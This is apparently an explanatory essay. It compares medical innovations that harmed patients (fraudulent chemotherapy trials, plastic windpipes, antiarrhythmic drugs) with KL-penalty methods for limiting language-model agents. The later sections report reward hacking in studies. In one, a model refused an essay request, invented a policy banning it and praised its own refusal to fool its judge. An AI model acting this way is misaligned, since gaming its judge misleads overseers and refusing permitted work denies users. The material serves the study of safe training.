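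One early trial seemed to justify high-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer. In 1995 Werner Bezwoda, a cancer specialist in Johannesburg, reported that among 90 women with advanced disease, median survival was 90 weeks for those given high doses and 45 weeks for the others. *High-dose chemotherapy of metastatic breast cancer*, a 1997 article that cites this trial, expressed the hope that the first randomised studies had brought the field to the "end of the beginning". Four other trials presented at a conference in May 1999 showed no survival benefit, while Bezwoda presented a second trial of his own that showed a large benefit.

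American researchers who hoped to build on Bezwoda's method went to Johannesburg in early 2000 to check the records. They found no signed consent forms, and the university's review committee had no record of approving the trial. Bezwoda then admitted giving the comparison group different drugs from the ones he had reported. A later audit discredited the 1995 trial too, and the journal retracted the paper.

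The honest trials were disappointing. An American trial of women with advanced disease, published in 2000, found that 32% of the transplant group were alive after three years, against 38% of the group on conventional chemotherapy, a difference that chance could explain. For women whose cancer had not spread so far but was likely to return, *High-Dose Chemotherapy Followed by Autologous Stem Cell Transplantation as a First-Line Therapy* brought together 14 randomised trials with 5,747 patients. Donald Berry and colleagues pooled 15 such trials in 2011 and found that transplants delayed relapse somewhat but had no clear effect on how long women lived.

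Most of the growth in transplants up to 1995 came before Bezwoda had published anything on them, so his fraud cannot have been its main cause. Doctors had a plausible theory and desperate patients, and the results in their own clinics looked like success.

### Synthetic windpipes

In 2008 the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini began replacing diseased windpipes with substitutes seeded with the patient's own stem cells. The first substitutes were windpipes from dead donors, stripped of the donor's cells, and later ones were plastic. The patient's cells were supposed to grow over the frame and turn it into living tissue. *Philosophy of Science Can Prevent Manslaughter* puts the number of patients at around twenty by 2015. It also recounts that in 2009 another surgeon, Pierre Delaere, warned in *The Lancet* that nobody had ever observed regeneration on this scale without a blood supply, in experiments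 or in patients.

Macchiarini gave plastic windpipes to three people at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden in 2011 and 2012. *Tracheal Replacement* describes two men, aged 37 and 30, with malignant tumours of the airway, and a 22-year-old woman whose earlier medical treatment had left an opening between her windpipe and the space around her lung. The three received four grafts in total. According to *The Growing Medical Need for Tracheal Replacement*, every patient developed disabling complications, including leaks at the joins and tissue that blocked the airway. The grafts did not grow blood vessels or a lining. All three died after repeated further operations.

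Nobody had obtained research ethics approval. Macchiarini's defenders described the operations as last-resort care for dying patients, which does not fit neatly into either research or practice. Swedish courts took years to settle whether that was a defence. Sowetan's *Italian surgeon found guilty in Sweden over patients' deaths* (2023) reports that a district court in 2022 acquitted Macchiarini of aggravated assault and gave him a suspended sentence for causing bodily harm to one patient. The Svea Court of Appeal (2023) convicted him of gross assault in all three cases and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Both courts found that the operations did not accord with "science and proven experience", the Swedish standard for medical care, but they disagreed about whether an emergency excused them. The lower court thought the two men's condition did, while the appeal judges thought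 all three patients could have lived for a significant time without the operations.

Macchiarini was also dishonest, so the case is partly about fraud. Karolinska Institutet's *The Macchiarini case has changed KI* records that the institute, a medical university linked to the hospital, dismissed him in 2016 and found him guilty of scientific misconduct in 2018. An honest surgeon might have stopped after the first patient, but could still have harmed that patient by acting on the same theory. Researchers later put similar grafts into large animals, and *Mechanical Discontinuity and Mechanobiology at the Graft–Host Junction* reports that every graft they evaluated narrowed at both ends. If someone had done that experiment and published it first, the operations would have been very hard to defend.

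### The heart-rhythm drugs

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested an accepted practice. Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these extra beats very effectively. In the 1980s many American doctors prescribed such drugs to heart attack survivors, reasoning that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. Some refused to enter patients in the trial because they thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo.

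The design favoured the drugs, because the patients in the main comparison had already responded well by the measure doctors were using. The investigators recruited survivors who averaged at least six extra beats an hour, and first gave each of them a drug openly to see whether it suppressed those beats. Patients for whom it did could then be randomly assigned to the same drug or a placebo.

In April 1989 the investigators stopped this part of the trial early. Their full report in 1991 covered 1,498 patients, followed for an average of ten months.

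| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs had more than doubled the death rate while suppressing extra heartbeats as doctors intended. In AI terms, the count of extra beats was a proxy reward, and improving it had reduced survival. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until 1991, when the investigators stopped that part too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it.

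A cardiologist could not easily have noticed this in the clinic. Among 40 such patients on encainide or flecainide, a doctor would expect about three deaths in ten months instead of one or two, in people already at risk of dying suddenly. In *Deadly Medicine* (1995), the journalist Thomas Moore estimated that these drugs killed tens of thousands of Americans. His estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from the trial to patients nobody studied, but even a tenth of it would be thousands of deaths. An AI agent trained to imitate careful cardiologists in 1988 would have prescribed the drugs too.

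### An operation that spread without trials

Surgeons traditionally tried to repair all of a badly injured patient's abdominal wounds in one operation. Some patients died because this took so long. They had lost so much blood that they grew cold and their blood became acidic and stopped clotting, and each problem made the others worse. In *damage control laparotomy*, the surgeon stops the worst bleeding and contamination, closes the abdomen temporarily and sends the patient to intensive care to be warmed and stabilised, then finishes the repairs a day or two later.

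There was little early evidence for damage control surgery. In 1983 Harlan Stone and colleagues described 31 patients whose blood had stopped clotting during surgery. One of the 14 who had the usual complete operation survived, compared with 11 of the 17 whose surgeons cut the operation short. A decade later Michael Rotondo and colleagues, who named the method "damage control", compared 46 patients and found no overall difference in survival. Among the 22 with the worst injuries, however, 10 of 13 survived with damage control and 1 of 9 without it. Neither study was randomised. Surgeons around the world adopted the method, and when Cochrane reviewers looked for randomised trials in 2013, they found none.

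It is now standard care for the most severely injured, and it probably deserves to be. When nearly everybody dies under the old method, a few dozen patients can be enough to show a large benefit. The transplant doctors were looking for a much smaller effect in women whose survival varied widely, and uncontrolled experience was nearly useless for detecting it.

Even this successful method was overused. Surgeons began to leave the abdomen open in patients who could have tolerated a complete operation, which exposed them to extra surgery and complications. A trauma centre in Houston later deliberately reduced its use of damage control from 39% to 23% of emergency abdominal operations, and deaths did not rise. The early studies had given good grounds for using the method on the worst cases, but nobody had established how badly injured a patient had to be to benefit.

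Surgery has many other examples of both benefit and harm. Birchley, Ives and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualising Surgical Innovation*, credit innovation with anaesthesia, antisepsis and keyhole surgery. They also list techniques that surgeons adopted widely, then abandoned because they did harm, such as an intestinal bypass for obesity and a device that cut fibroids into pieces inside the body.

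### The IDEAL stages

Operations have no equivalent of the staged trials that a new drug goes through. Surgeons and research specialists met in Oxford from 2007 to 2009 to design one, and called it IDEAL, after its stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. Hirst, Philippou and colleagues (2019), in *No surgical innovation without evaluation*, updated it, and the IDEAL Collaboration's *2019 Update of the IDEAL Framework* sets out the details in a long table. In outline:

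| Stage | Main question | Patients | Usual study | Research ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea (1) | What is the new treatment, and why do patients need it? | One to nine | Structured case report | For selected planned operations |
| Development (2a) | Is the technique stable enough for others to copy? | A few tens | Small study that follows patients forward, usually in one hospital | Yes |
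| Exploration (2b) | What would prevent a fair trial? | Often over 100 | Study across several hospitals, or a small trial run | Yes |
| Assessment (3) | Is it better than current practice? | Hundreds or more | Randomised trial if possible | Yes |
| Long-term study (4) | Does it cause rare or late harm? | All who receive it | Registry | No, it is now routine care |

Under the 2019 update, innovators should also carry out any feasible study, such as one on animals or in a simulator, that could reveal a predictable risk to the first patient before they treat that patient. The windpipe operations lacked this step.

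During development, surgeons keep changing the technique, so averaging their results would hide the effects of those changes. Under the IDEAL framework, surgeons should instead report every patient in order, noting each change and the reason for it. Hirst and colleagues describe a two-surgeon team learning to remove the oesophagus with a robot. The surgeons published blood loss, operating time and complications for each case from the first onwards, and explained which patients they had turned down. Such reports can help other teams avoid repeating modifications that failed.

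The exploration stage exists because surgical trials often fail when people disagree about who should have the operation or what to measure. In one exploration-stage study, 20 hospitals followed women with fibroids who chose to have the womb removed, only the fibroids removed, or the fibroids destroyed with focused ultrasound. Complications differed so much between the three treatments that no doctor could have been undecided about them, so a trial on that question was impossible. Quality of life after six months was so similar that a trial would have needed an enormous number of women to detect a difference. But nobody knew how often the fibroids came back, and a trial could still answer that.

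Timing matters most at the assessment stage. Hirst and colleagues want the trial to start soon after the technique settles and before surgeons use it widely, since doctors and patients who have already made up their minds will refuse to have the treatment chosen at random. The breast cancer trials struggled with this problem for years. Registries can then reveal late failures, as they did with metal-on-metal hip joints, and "indication creep", the gradual extension of a treatment to patients it was not meant for. A good registry might have revealed the overuse of damage control surgery sooner.

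Surgeons mostly remain free to ignore the IDEAL framework. By October 2017, 552 papers had cited its main publications, but Hirst and colleagues admit that its international use "remains limited". They also want surgeons to register every first use of a procedure in a human, including failures. Surgeons have a reason not to, because a public record of a failure could help a patient sue, so Hirst and colleagues suggest legal protection like that for investigations of transport accidents.

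### Committees and identification tools

Many hospitals have a committee that must approve a new procedure before a surgeon first uses it there. The American Pediatric Surgical Association's *Innovative Therapy White Paper* (2016) describes how one might work. The surgeon submits a written application covering the evidence, the risks, any conflicts of interest, the number of patients and a plan for monitoring results. The head of the surgeon's division and one or two people who don't usually treat such patients then assemble a team to review the application. An observer watches the surgeon's first operations, typically two to four, and reviewers examine the results of at least the first five. If no published evidence supports the procedure, the surgeon should normally use it only in a trial that an ethics committee has approved. The exception is an urgent case with no standard alternative,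 where the association recommends involving the hospital's ethics committee.

To decide what should be handled this way, the association lists signs of an innovation, including a significant change in technique or equipment, a first use at the hospital, an effect on costs or staffing, and enough risk to make independent review worthwhile. It exempts "incremental variations", meaning minor modifications that are unlikely to increase the risk or greatly lengthen the anaesthetic.

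Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia developed a checklist for the same purpose, the Macquarie Surgical Innovation Identification Tool. Surgeons use it to consider whether a technique, tool or device is new in itself, or new for the group of patients, condition or part of the body they plan to use it on. They also answer questions about earlier evidence, special preparation and whether the result would be worth publishing, since an operation worth reporting in a journal is unlikely to be routine.

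Birchley and colleagues find the checklist useful but incomplete. They argue that "new" is not much clearer than "innovative", since almost every new procedure has familiar parts. The checklist deliberately flags too many cases and leaves the surgeon to dismiss the false alarms. Surgeons therefore judge their own work, even though they may have a financial or professional interest in the answer and often disagree about what innovation is. The Macquarie team has considered putting the questions to everyone in the operating theatre, but Birchley and colleagues doubt that this would help much, because junior staff may not contradict the surgeon.

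The best evidence on what committees do comes from *Healthcare organization policy recommendations for the governance of surgical innovation* (2022). Cousins, Richards and colleagues asked 157 hospital organisations in England and Wales for their policies on new procedures, and 20 had none. The researchers analysed 113 policies, of which 50 were past their review date. Nearly all of the 113 explained when a surgeon needed the hospital's approval, but only 34 explained when a surgeon needed approval from a research ethics committee. The policies also differed on procedures that nobody had ever performed anywhere, with seven sending the surgeon to a research ethics committee and six to the hospital's own committee.

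A committee's decisions may differ from policy, so Blazeby, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *The governance of surgical innovation in the UK National Health Service*, followed the committees of five English hospitals for a year. The committees considered 35 procedures, three at more than one hospital. National guidance existed for 16, and the committees followed it for 10. For the other six, they mostly chose lighter oversight than the guidance recommended. In the 22 decisions without national guidance, they approved 18 procedures as standard care with an audit of results, sent three to research and rejected one.

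Some of these decisions are hard to defend. Two hospitals considered the same new device for narrowing of the urethra, and one restricted it to research while the other approved it as standard care. Three hospitals approved robotic surgery by citing guidance on ordinary keyhole surgery. The hospitals knew that researchers were watching them, so committees elsewhere may be laxer. But the study doesn't show that patients were harmed. Many of the procedures were small modifications, and in the two cases that hospitals reported to the national guidance body, it agreed that standard care was appropriate. A committee that approves nearly everything may be failing, or it may be seeing mostly sensible requests. Only data on patients' outcomes could show which is true, and no national database of such procedures exists.

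### When is an operation new?

All these schemes depend on somebody noticing that a procedure is new. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Surgical Innovation, New Techniques and Technologies* (2019) acknowledges that surgeons have no agreed definition of a new procedure. A factory can make every tablet of a drug almost identical, but an operation depends on the patient's anatomy and the surgeon's hands, and surgeons adjust their technique all the time.

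In *Cutting Surgical Practices at the Joints* (2006), the philosopher Alex John London describes why some surgeons object to separating innovative from standard surgery. The extreme view is that every operation is a unique response to a unique problem, so all surgery is innovation and no line separates new from standard. A more moderate view is that such a line might exist in theory, but enforcing it would stifle useful improvisation.

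London replies with what he calls the *dilemma of dynamism*. Surgeons say their freedom to vary operations deserves protection because it leads to progress. If operations were really too different to compare, surgeons could not learn from one to the next, and varying them would not lead to progress. If surgeons can learn from earlier operations, then operations are similar enough for researchers to compare too. Either way, the argument for exempting surgery from evaluation fails.

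He then suggests distinguishing procedures by their goal first. For breast cancer, removing the whole breast and the chest muscles is a different kind of operation from removing the tumour and a margin around it. Operations with the same goal can still differ in their main steps, as open and keyhole surgery do. Smaller differences count only if they are likely to affect how well the patient does. For example, changing from transparent gloves to blue ones does not create a new procedure unless the colour affects the result.

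The dilemma refutes the extreme view, but the gloves test is harder to use than it looks. It requires a belief about whether a change will matter, and for many changes that is uncertain. One of the English committees considered using glue to fix the mesh in a hernia repair. Using glue might matter as little as wearing blue gloves, or the glue might fail after five years. The American association's exemption for modifications "unlikely to increase risk" has the same weakness.

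London could fairly answer that the line between new and standard treatment matters less than surgeons suggest. Nobody needed a definition to see that plastic windpipes and near-lethal doses of chemotherapy were new. Older treatments can be uncertain too, as the heart-rhythm drugs were. London argues that people ask whether a treatment is standard mainly as a substitute for asking whether it works, and that customary use is a poor guide to whether it works when nobody has checked. On this view, the duty to collect evidence should grow with the uncertainty about a treatment, whether it is old or new.

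The evidence need not come from a large trial. London points out that predictions from a heart disease database at Duke University agreed well with the three main randomised trials of coronary bypass surgery. He also mentions *tracker trials*, which follow a technique while surgeons are still changing it. He makes an exception for surgeons who face an unforeseen emergency with no workable standard treatment, and says they may even have a duty to improvise. That exception covers the first surgeons to cut short an operation on a dying trauma patient, but not those who planned to do the same the following month, who could have started keeping comparable records.

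### Assessing every alteration

Birchley and colleagues in Bristol concluded that hospitals should stop trying to define innovation. They reviewed 72 discussions of the term and found people using it in conflicting ways, often implying that the new thing is better. They would drop the word from regulation and look directly for changes in risk. The NIHR Bristol Biomedical Research Centre's *Eliminating ‘innovation’?* adds that the word can help an unethical surgeon avoid scrutiny and mislead patients.

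*The Future of Surgery* (Blazeby and Benger, 2025) brought the idea to working surgeons in the bulletin of their professional body in England. According to the summary in *Transparent oversight is key to safe surgical innovation* (Moura, 2025), surgeons would carry out a structured risk assessment whenever they changed their practice, including when they used a different device or chose different patients. The result would guide what they tell the patient, what they record and who else must approve the change. They would notify the hospital before using a new or modified procedure, and a national database would list the procedures that hospitals had approved.

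This would stop hospitals from treating robotic surgery as merely a form of keyhole surgery, since they would have to ask what the robot changes. It would also catch a series of small steps, each too minor to count as an innovation, provided that somebody compared the latest version with the original and not just with the previous one.

Surgeons alter something in almost every operation, so a full assessment each time would create an absurd amount of paperwork. A quick first check could screen out trivial changes such as blue gloves, but it would bring back part of the problem of defining what counts as an innovation. The surgeon would usually make that check, and Moura notes that innovators tend to underestimate risks out of optimism. A second person could check planned changes, but could hardly check one that a surgeon makes in the middle of an operation.

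The proposal also applies only when someone changes their practice. A cardiologist who prescribed encainide in 1988 exactly as in 1987 would have had no change to assess.

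## How does KL-anchoring limit an agent, and how well does it work?

KL-anchoring penalizes an agent for moving away from its reference policy. If the penalty is large enough, the agent will hardly depart from that policy, for better or worse. Developers usually use a much smaller penalty, which has sometimes prevented reward hacking and sometimes made no visible difference. Many developers who train models to reason have dropped the penalty.

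### How the penalty changes a decision

In KL-anchored training, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here *r(a)* is the proxy reward for action *a*, so the sum is the agent's expected proxy reward. The penalty weight β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

For a single situation, the best policy has an exact formula. Define

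$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Substituting the formula for KL divergence into the objective and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The agent's choice of policy doesn't affect Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. This best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Lambert calls this policy the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models.

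Suppose clinicians choose between treatments A, B and C for the same complaint, and the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| | A | B | C | Divergence from clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0 nats |
| Agent, β = 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 0.12 nats |
| Agent, β = 0.25 | 3% | 14% | 84% | 3.7 nats |

The formula multiplies C's probability, before rescaling, by about 7.4 when β = 1 and by about 2,980 when β = 0.25. Cutting the penalty to a quarter therefore makes a rarely used treatment the usual one.

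How strongly β limits the agent also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.1 may be strict in one system and negligible in another.

### When the reward is wrong

Suppose the proxy overrates C. Patients like C, but it sometimes damages their kidneys, and its true value is −10, not the 2 that the proxy assigns. The clinicians use C so rarely that the average true value of their decisions is about −0.01. The average falls to −0.41 for the agent with β = 1 and to −8.2 for the agent with β = 0.25. Meanwhile, the average proxy reward rises from 0.11 to 0.32 to 1.81, so a developer watching only the proxy would see steady improvement.

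For each point by which the proxy overrates an action, the action's odds grow by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.25. Under a light penalty, the agent's behavior is therefore very sensitive to mistakes in the reward.

But if the proxy is right and C is the best treatment, the more cautious agent withholds it from 94% of patients. The clinicians' 1% rate shows how often they chose C, but not why. They may have known about the kidneys, or C may have been new or expensive. Whoever sets β is guessing how far to trust the reward over the clinicians' habits, and the same β applies to every action, including those where the clinicians had excellent reasons.

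### What a budget of nats permits

A developer can instead cap the divergence at a fixed budget. If an event, such as "the patient receives C", has probability *p* under the reference policy, the agent can make it certain by copying that policy but leaving out every action that doesn't bring the event about. Each remaining action becomes 1/*p* times as likely, so the divergence is ln(1/*p*). A budget of *b* nats therefore lets the agent make certain any event whose reference probability is at least exp(−*b*).

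An agent that always chooses C has a KL divergence from the clinicians of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. A limit of 7 nats would let it always choose something the clinicians do once in 1,100 cases, and a limit of 14 nats would allow something they do once in 1.2 million.

Smaller KL budgets also allow more departure from human practice than they seem to. With a budget of one nat, an agent can raise the probability of an action from one in a million to about 9.5%. This enormous increase fits within the budget because the KL formula weights it by the new probability, which is still below a tenth. If the action could kill a patient, that probability would be dangerously high.

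Small divergences also add up over a long answer. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the divergence for a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. An average of 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 500 tokens. That is enough for the agent to always give an answer that the reference model would give once in 22,000 attempts.

### Capping the ratio instead

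In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit, in an agent called a *quantilizer*. It ranks actions by proxy reward, keeps the best-scoring fraction *q* of the reference policy's probability, and chooses at random from that fraction. With *q* = 10%, the agent in the example would keep all of C's 1% and all of B's 9%, so it would choose C 10% of the time and B 90% of the time.

No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, here ten times. For any harm *h* that is never negative, it follows that

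$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,h(a)$$

where π_q is the quantilizer's policy. Its expected harm is at most ten times the clinicians' expected harm. Nobody has to know what the harm is or how to measure it, which is the attraction of the method. Among all policies that obey the same cap on every action, the quantilizer also earns the most proxy reward.

The quantilizer in the example has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A KL-anchored agent with the same divergence would have a β of about 0.35 and choose C 56% of the time, compared with 10% for the quantilizer. It would earn more proxy reward (1.4 against 1.1 on average), but if C damages kidneys, it would do more than five times as much damage. The quantilizer could raise the probability of the one-in-a-million action only to one in 100,000.

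The guarantee is relative to the reference policy, though, so it is weak when people already do harm often. If clinicians give unjustified antibiotics in a quarter of bronchitis visits, an agent could give them in every visit, since that is only a fourfold increase. The caps also multiply over a series of decisions. If an agent makes ten decisions under a tenfold cap, a particular sequence could become ten billion times as likely. Applying the cap to whole plans avoids this, but then the agent needs reliable samples of the plans people would follow.

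*Best-of-n* sampling, a common way of using language models, comes close to this design. The reference model writes *n* answers, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. No answer can become more than *n* times as likely as it was under the reference model alone.

### Overoptimisation

The KL penalty became widespread through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. According to Lambert, researchers had used KL penalties on dialogue agents by 2017. The 2019 paper that first applied human feedback to language models used a target divergence instead of a fixed β. A controller raised β by up to 2% at each update when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence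 was below. Later developers mostly chose a small fixed β.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a model moves away from its starting point. Asking people to judge every version of a model would be expensive, so they let a "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled the data for training a proxy reward model, and it scored the results. As training on the proxy continued, the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern they called *overoptimisation*. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a curve of this form:

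$$R(d)=d\,(a-c\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The constants *a* and *c* depend on the reward model's size and how much data it was trained on. The curve peaks where ln *d* = *a*/*c* − 1 and returns to its starting level where ln *d* = *a*/*c*. So the entire gain is gone once the divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty produced no measurable improvement in this curve. For a given divergence, the model reached a higher proxy score with the penalty, but its gold score was no better. The penalty could keep a model from reaching the point where its answers got worse, but stopping training early would have had much the same effect.

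Removing the separate reward model didn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Performance again rose and then fell as the model moved further from its starting point. The 2022 formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not prevent the decline.

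### A sweep of penalty weights

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a heavier penalty would help in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained language models on grades from 0 to 9 given by other language models acting as judges. A much larger model served as the gold standard for training the judges and for grading the finished models. Some judges gave a grade immediately, while others reasoned in writing first.

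Most models trained with the immediate judges eventually received the top grade from their own judge, while their grades from the gold standard collapsed. Liu and colleagues then tested the largest immediate judge with no KL penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five settings led to similar reward hacking.

The budget calculation suggests why. At β = 0.1, one extra point of reward offsets the penalty for 10 nats of divergence, and at β = 0.001 it offsets the penalty for 1,000. This conversion is rough because the training algorithm rescales the rewards. A trick that reliably raises the judge's score can therefore outweigh the penalty even if the original model would almost never have used it. The sweep shows that these weights were too small for that judge. A large enough weight must work, since it would keep the model at its starting point, but there would then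 be little reason to train it.

The gold-standard grades rose along with the judge's own when the judge reasoned first, which made these judges seem much better, but the gold standard also gave high marks to answers that didn't do the task. Asked for an essay on habits for success, for example, one model refused, invented a platform policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising its refusal. GPT-4.1 also gave this kind of answer high marks. On a separate creative-writing test, it preferred the model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

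A strong KL penalty might have stopped this, because an ordinary chatbot hardly ever refuses such a request, but Liu and colleagues report their sweep only for the immediate judges. The episode is also a warning about this line of research, which often relies on a gold-standard model in place of people, because a rising gold score may mean that the agent is giving better answers or that it is getting better at fooling the gold-standard model.

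### Penalising unreliable rewards

Distance from the reference policy matters partly because reward models become less accurate on unfamiliar answers. Some researchers have therefore tried to reduce the influence of unreliable rewards directly and compared the results with those of a plain KL penalty.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) modifies a common training method. In that method, the model writes several answers to the same request, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If a slight change to the reward model would move an answer to the other side of the average, the update may be pushing the model the wrong way. The modified method calculates how large a change would move each answer across the average. It reduces the influence of answers that need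 only a small change, and reverses that influence for the most fragile ones.

They tested the new method on a one-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, using a gold reward model to compare its summaries with human-written ones. With β = 0.01, the model won 21.0% of comparisons at the end of ordinary training and 60.0% with the new method. During ordinary training, the proxy reward model's accuracy on the model's own summaries fell towards 50%, which is chance. With the new method it stayed around 60%, which is better but still low.

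The method still needed the KL anchor. With the KL penalty's weight β at 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without the method. At 0.005 and 0.01, adding the method to the penalty beat using the penalty alone. One larger model did worse with the method (66.0%) than with ordinary training (66.9%) or a rival method (78.3%).

Under ordinary training in this experiment, the gold score peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats. A policy that far from the reference could always produce a summary to which the reference gives a probability of one in 10^43. No quantilizer would allow a divergence close to that, yet the summaries at that point were the best that ordinary training produced. A large divergence is evidently compatible with good work when the task is harmless and most of the possible changes are stylistic.

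*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) argues that reward hacking often depends on narrow peaks in the reward, where a slightly different answer would score much worse. For example, an incorrect answer might fool a judge only when it has one peculiar layout. The paper's method, *gradient regularisation*, penalises steepness so that training favours broad regions of high reward. It doesn't limit distance from the reference policy.

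On a test of general instructions, a three-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with no safeguard. The penalty clearly helped here, unlike in the sweep by Liu and colleagues, perhaps because the researchers tuned its strength for each model and stopped training early. The researchers also acknowledge that their method could lead a model to a broad region where the reward is wrong.

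### Moving the reference policy

A developer can also loosen the anchor with a *reference reset*, which means replacing the reference policy with the agent's current policy and continuing training with the same β.

At the optimum, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β), so *i* rounds give the same result as a single round with a penalty of β/*i*. In the three-treatment example, four rounds at β = 1 raise the probability of C from 1% to 6%, 26%, 60% and then 84%. No round moves the agent more than about 0.3 nats from the previous one, but it ends up 3.7 nats from the clinicians. Surgeons can drift similarly when they compare each modification only with the previous one.

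Ackermann and colleagues found that resets raised the win rate of the one-billion-parameter summarising model from 62.2% to 78.1%, higher than any fixed penalty weight β they tried. Three of the four models they tested improved a lot, while the fourth fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. They attribute the gains to the long periods of training between resets, which let the model settle in flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate.

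The 62.2% baseline deserves some suspicion. Ono and colleagues, whose team included several of the same people, trained the same model on the same task with a KL penalty and got 21.0%. The two studies used different settings and training lengths, but a gap that large suggests tuning can matter as much as the choice of method.

Other developers use a moving anchor mainly to keep training stable. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for reaching correct answers in fewer tokens. A model that changes too quickly under this reward can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason, so they penalised divergence from a periodically refreshed reference policy. One model's answers to school maths problems became 22% shorter, with accuracy unchanged at 91%. The comparison model had the same kind of anchor,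 so the experiment doesn't show how much the anchor contributed.

Developers can also weaken the KL penalty over time. *ANCHOR* (2026) does this for agents that learn first from a fixed set of records and then from their own experience. The penalty is strongest at the start of the second phase. On three tasks, a starting weight of 2.0 kept the agent closer to its original policy than a weight of 0.5, but the gap narrowed as the penalty weakened. A weakening penalty protects the agent from forgetting what it knows during its first attempts, but provides much less protection against what the agent does later.

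### Slack and misplaced anchors

A fixed reference policy doesn't help if the penalty is too weak to keep the agent near it. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book based on small training runs, calls this failure "reference drift". The reward rises steadily and the run looks successful, but the divergence climbs without limit and scores on separate test questions fall, typically between training steps 100 and 300. Verma recommends a β of at least 0.001, but that was too low in the summarising experiment by Ono and colleagues, so it is not enough in every case. Verma also advises against refreshing the reference policy if its purpose is to preserve the original model's abilities.

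The weight set for the KL penalty in a configuration file may not reflect how strongly the penalty acts. Some training programs sample a group of answers and skip the group if the answers provide no contrast to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives an example with groups of eight and a behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand. Only about one group in 125 leads to an update. Since the penalty acts only during updates, its pull per sampled group is about 125 times weaker than if every group led to one.

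The opposite problem arises when the reference policy's uncertainty is too low. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots anchored to neural networks trained on expert demonstrations. For each situation, the network gave an average action and a spread around it. The spread should widen in situations unlike the demonstrations, where the network has little data, but it shrank almost to zero.

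This matters because the penalty for a given change in the average is inversely proportional to the square of the spread. Suppose a reference policy recommends a drug dose with a spread of 0.1 units, and the agent prefers an average dose 0.2 units higher with the same spread. The divergence is 2 nats. If both spreads shrink to 0.01, the same change in dose produces a divergence of 200 nats. The anchor therefore restricted the agent most where the least evidence supported it, which made training slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a statistical model that becomes less certain away from the demonstrations, and their robots learned much better. Even a well-calibrated anchor can be a poor guide in new situations, as the next section explains.

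### Why reasoning models often train without the penalty

When a model learns to solve maths problems or write programs, the developer can often replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with the correct one or runs the code against tests. These checks are much harder to exploit than a reward model, so staying close to the original model is less useful. A KL penalty also does more harm here, because it discourages the model from reasoning in ways it rarely did before.

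Ackermann and colleagues trained two small models on school maths problems with two kinds of reward. One was an exact check of the answer and its format, and the other was a grade from a small language model that had access to the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved.

| Reward | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
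|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
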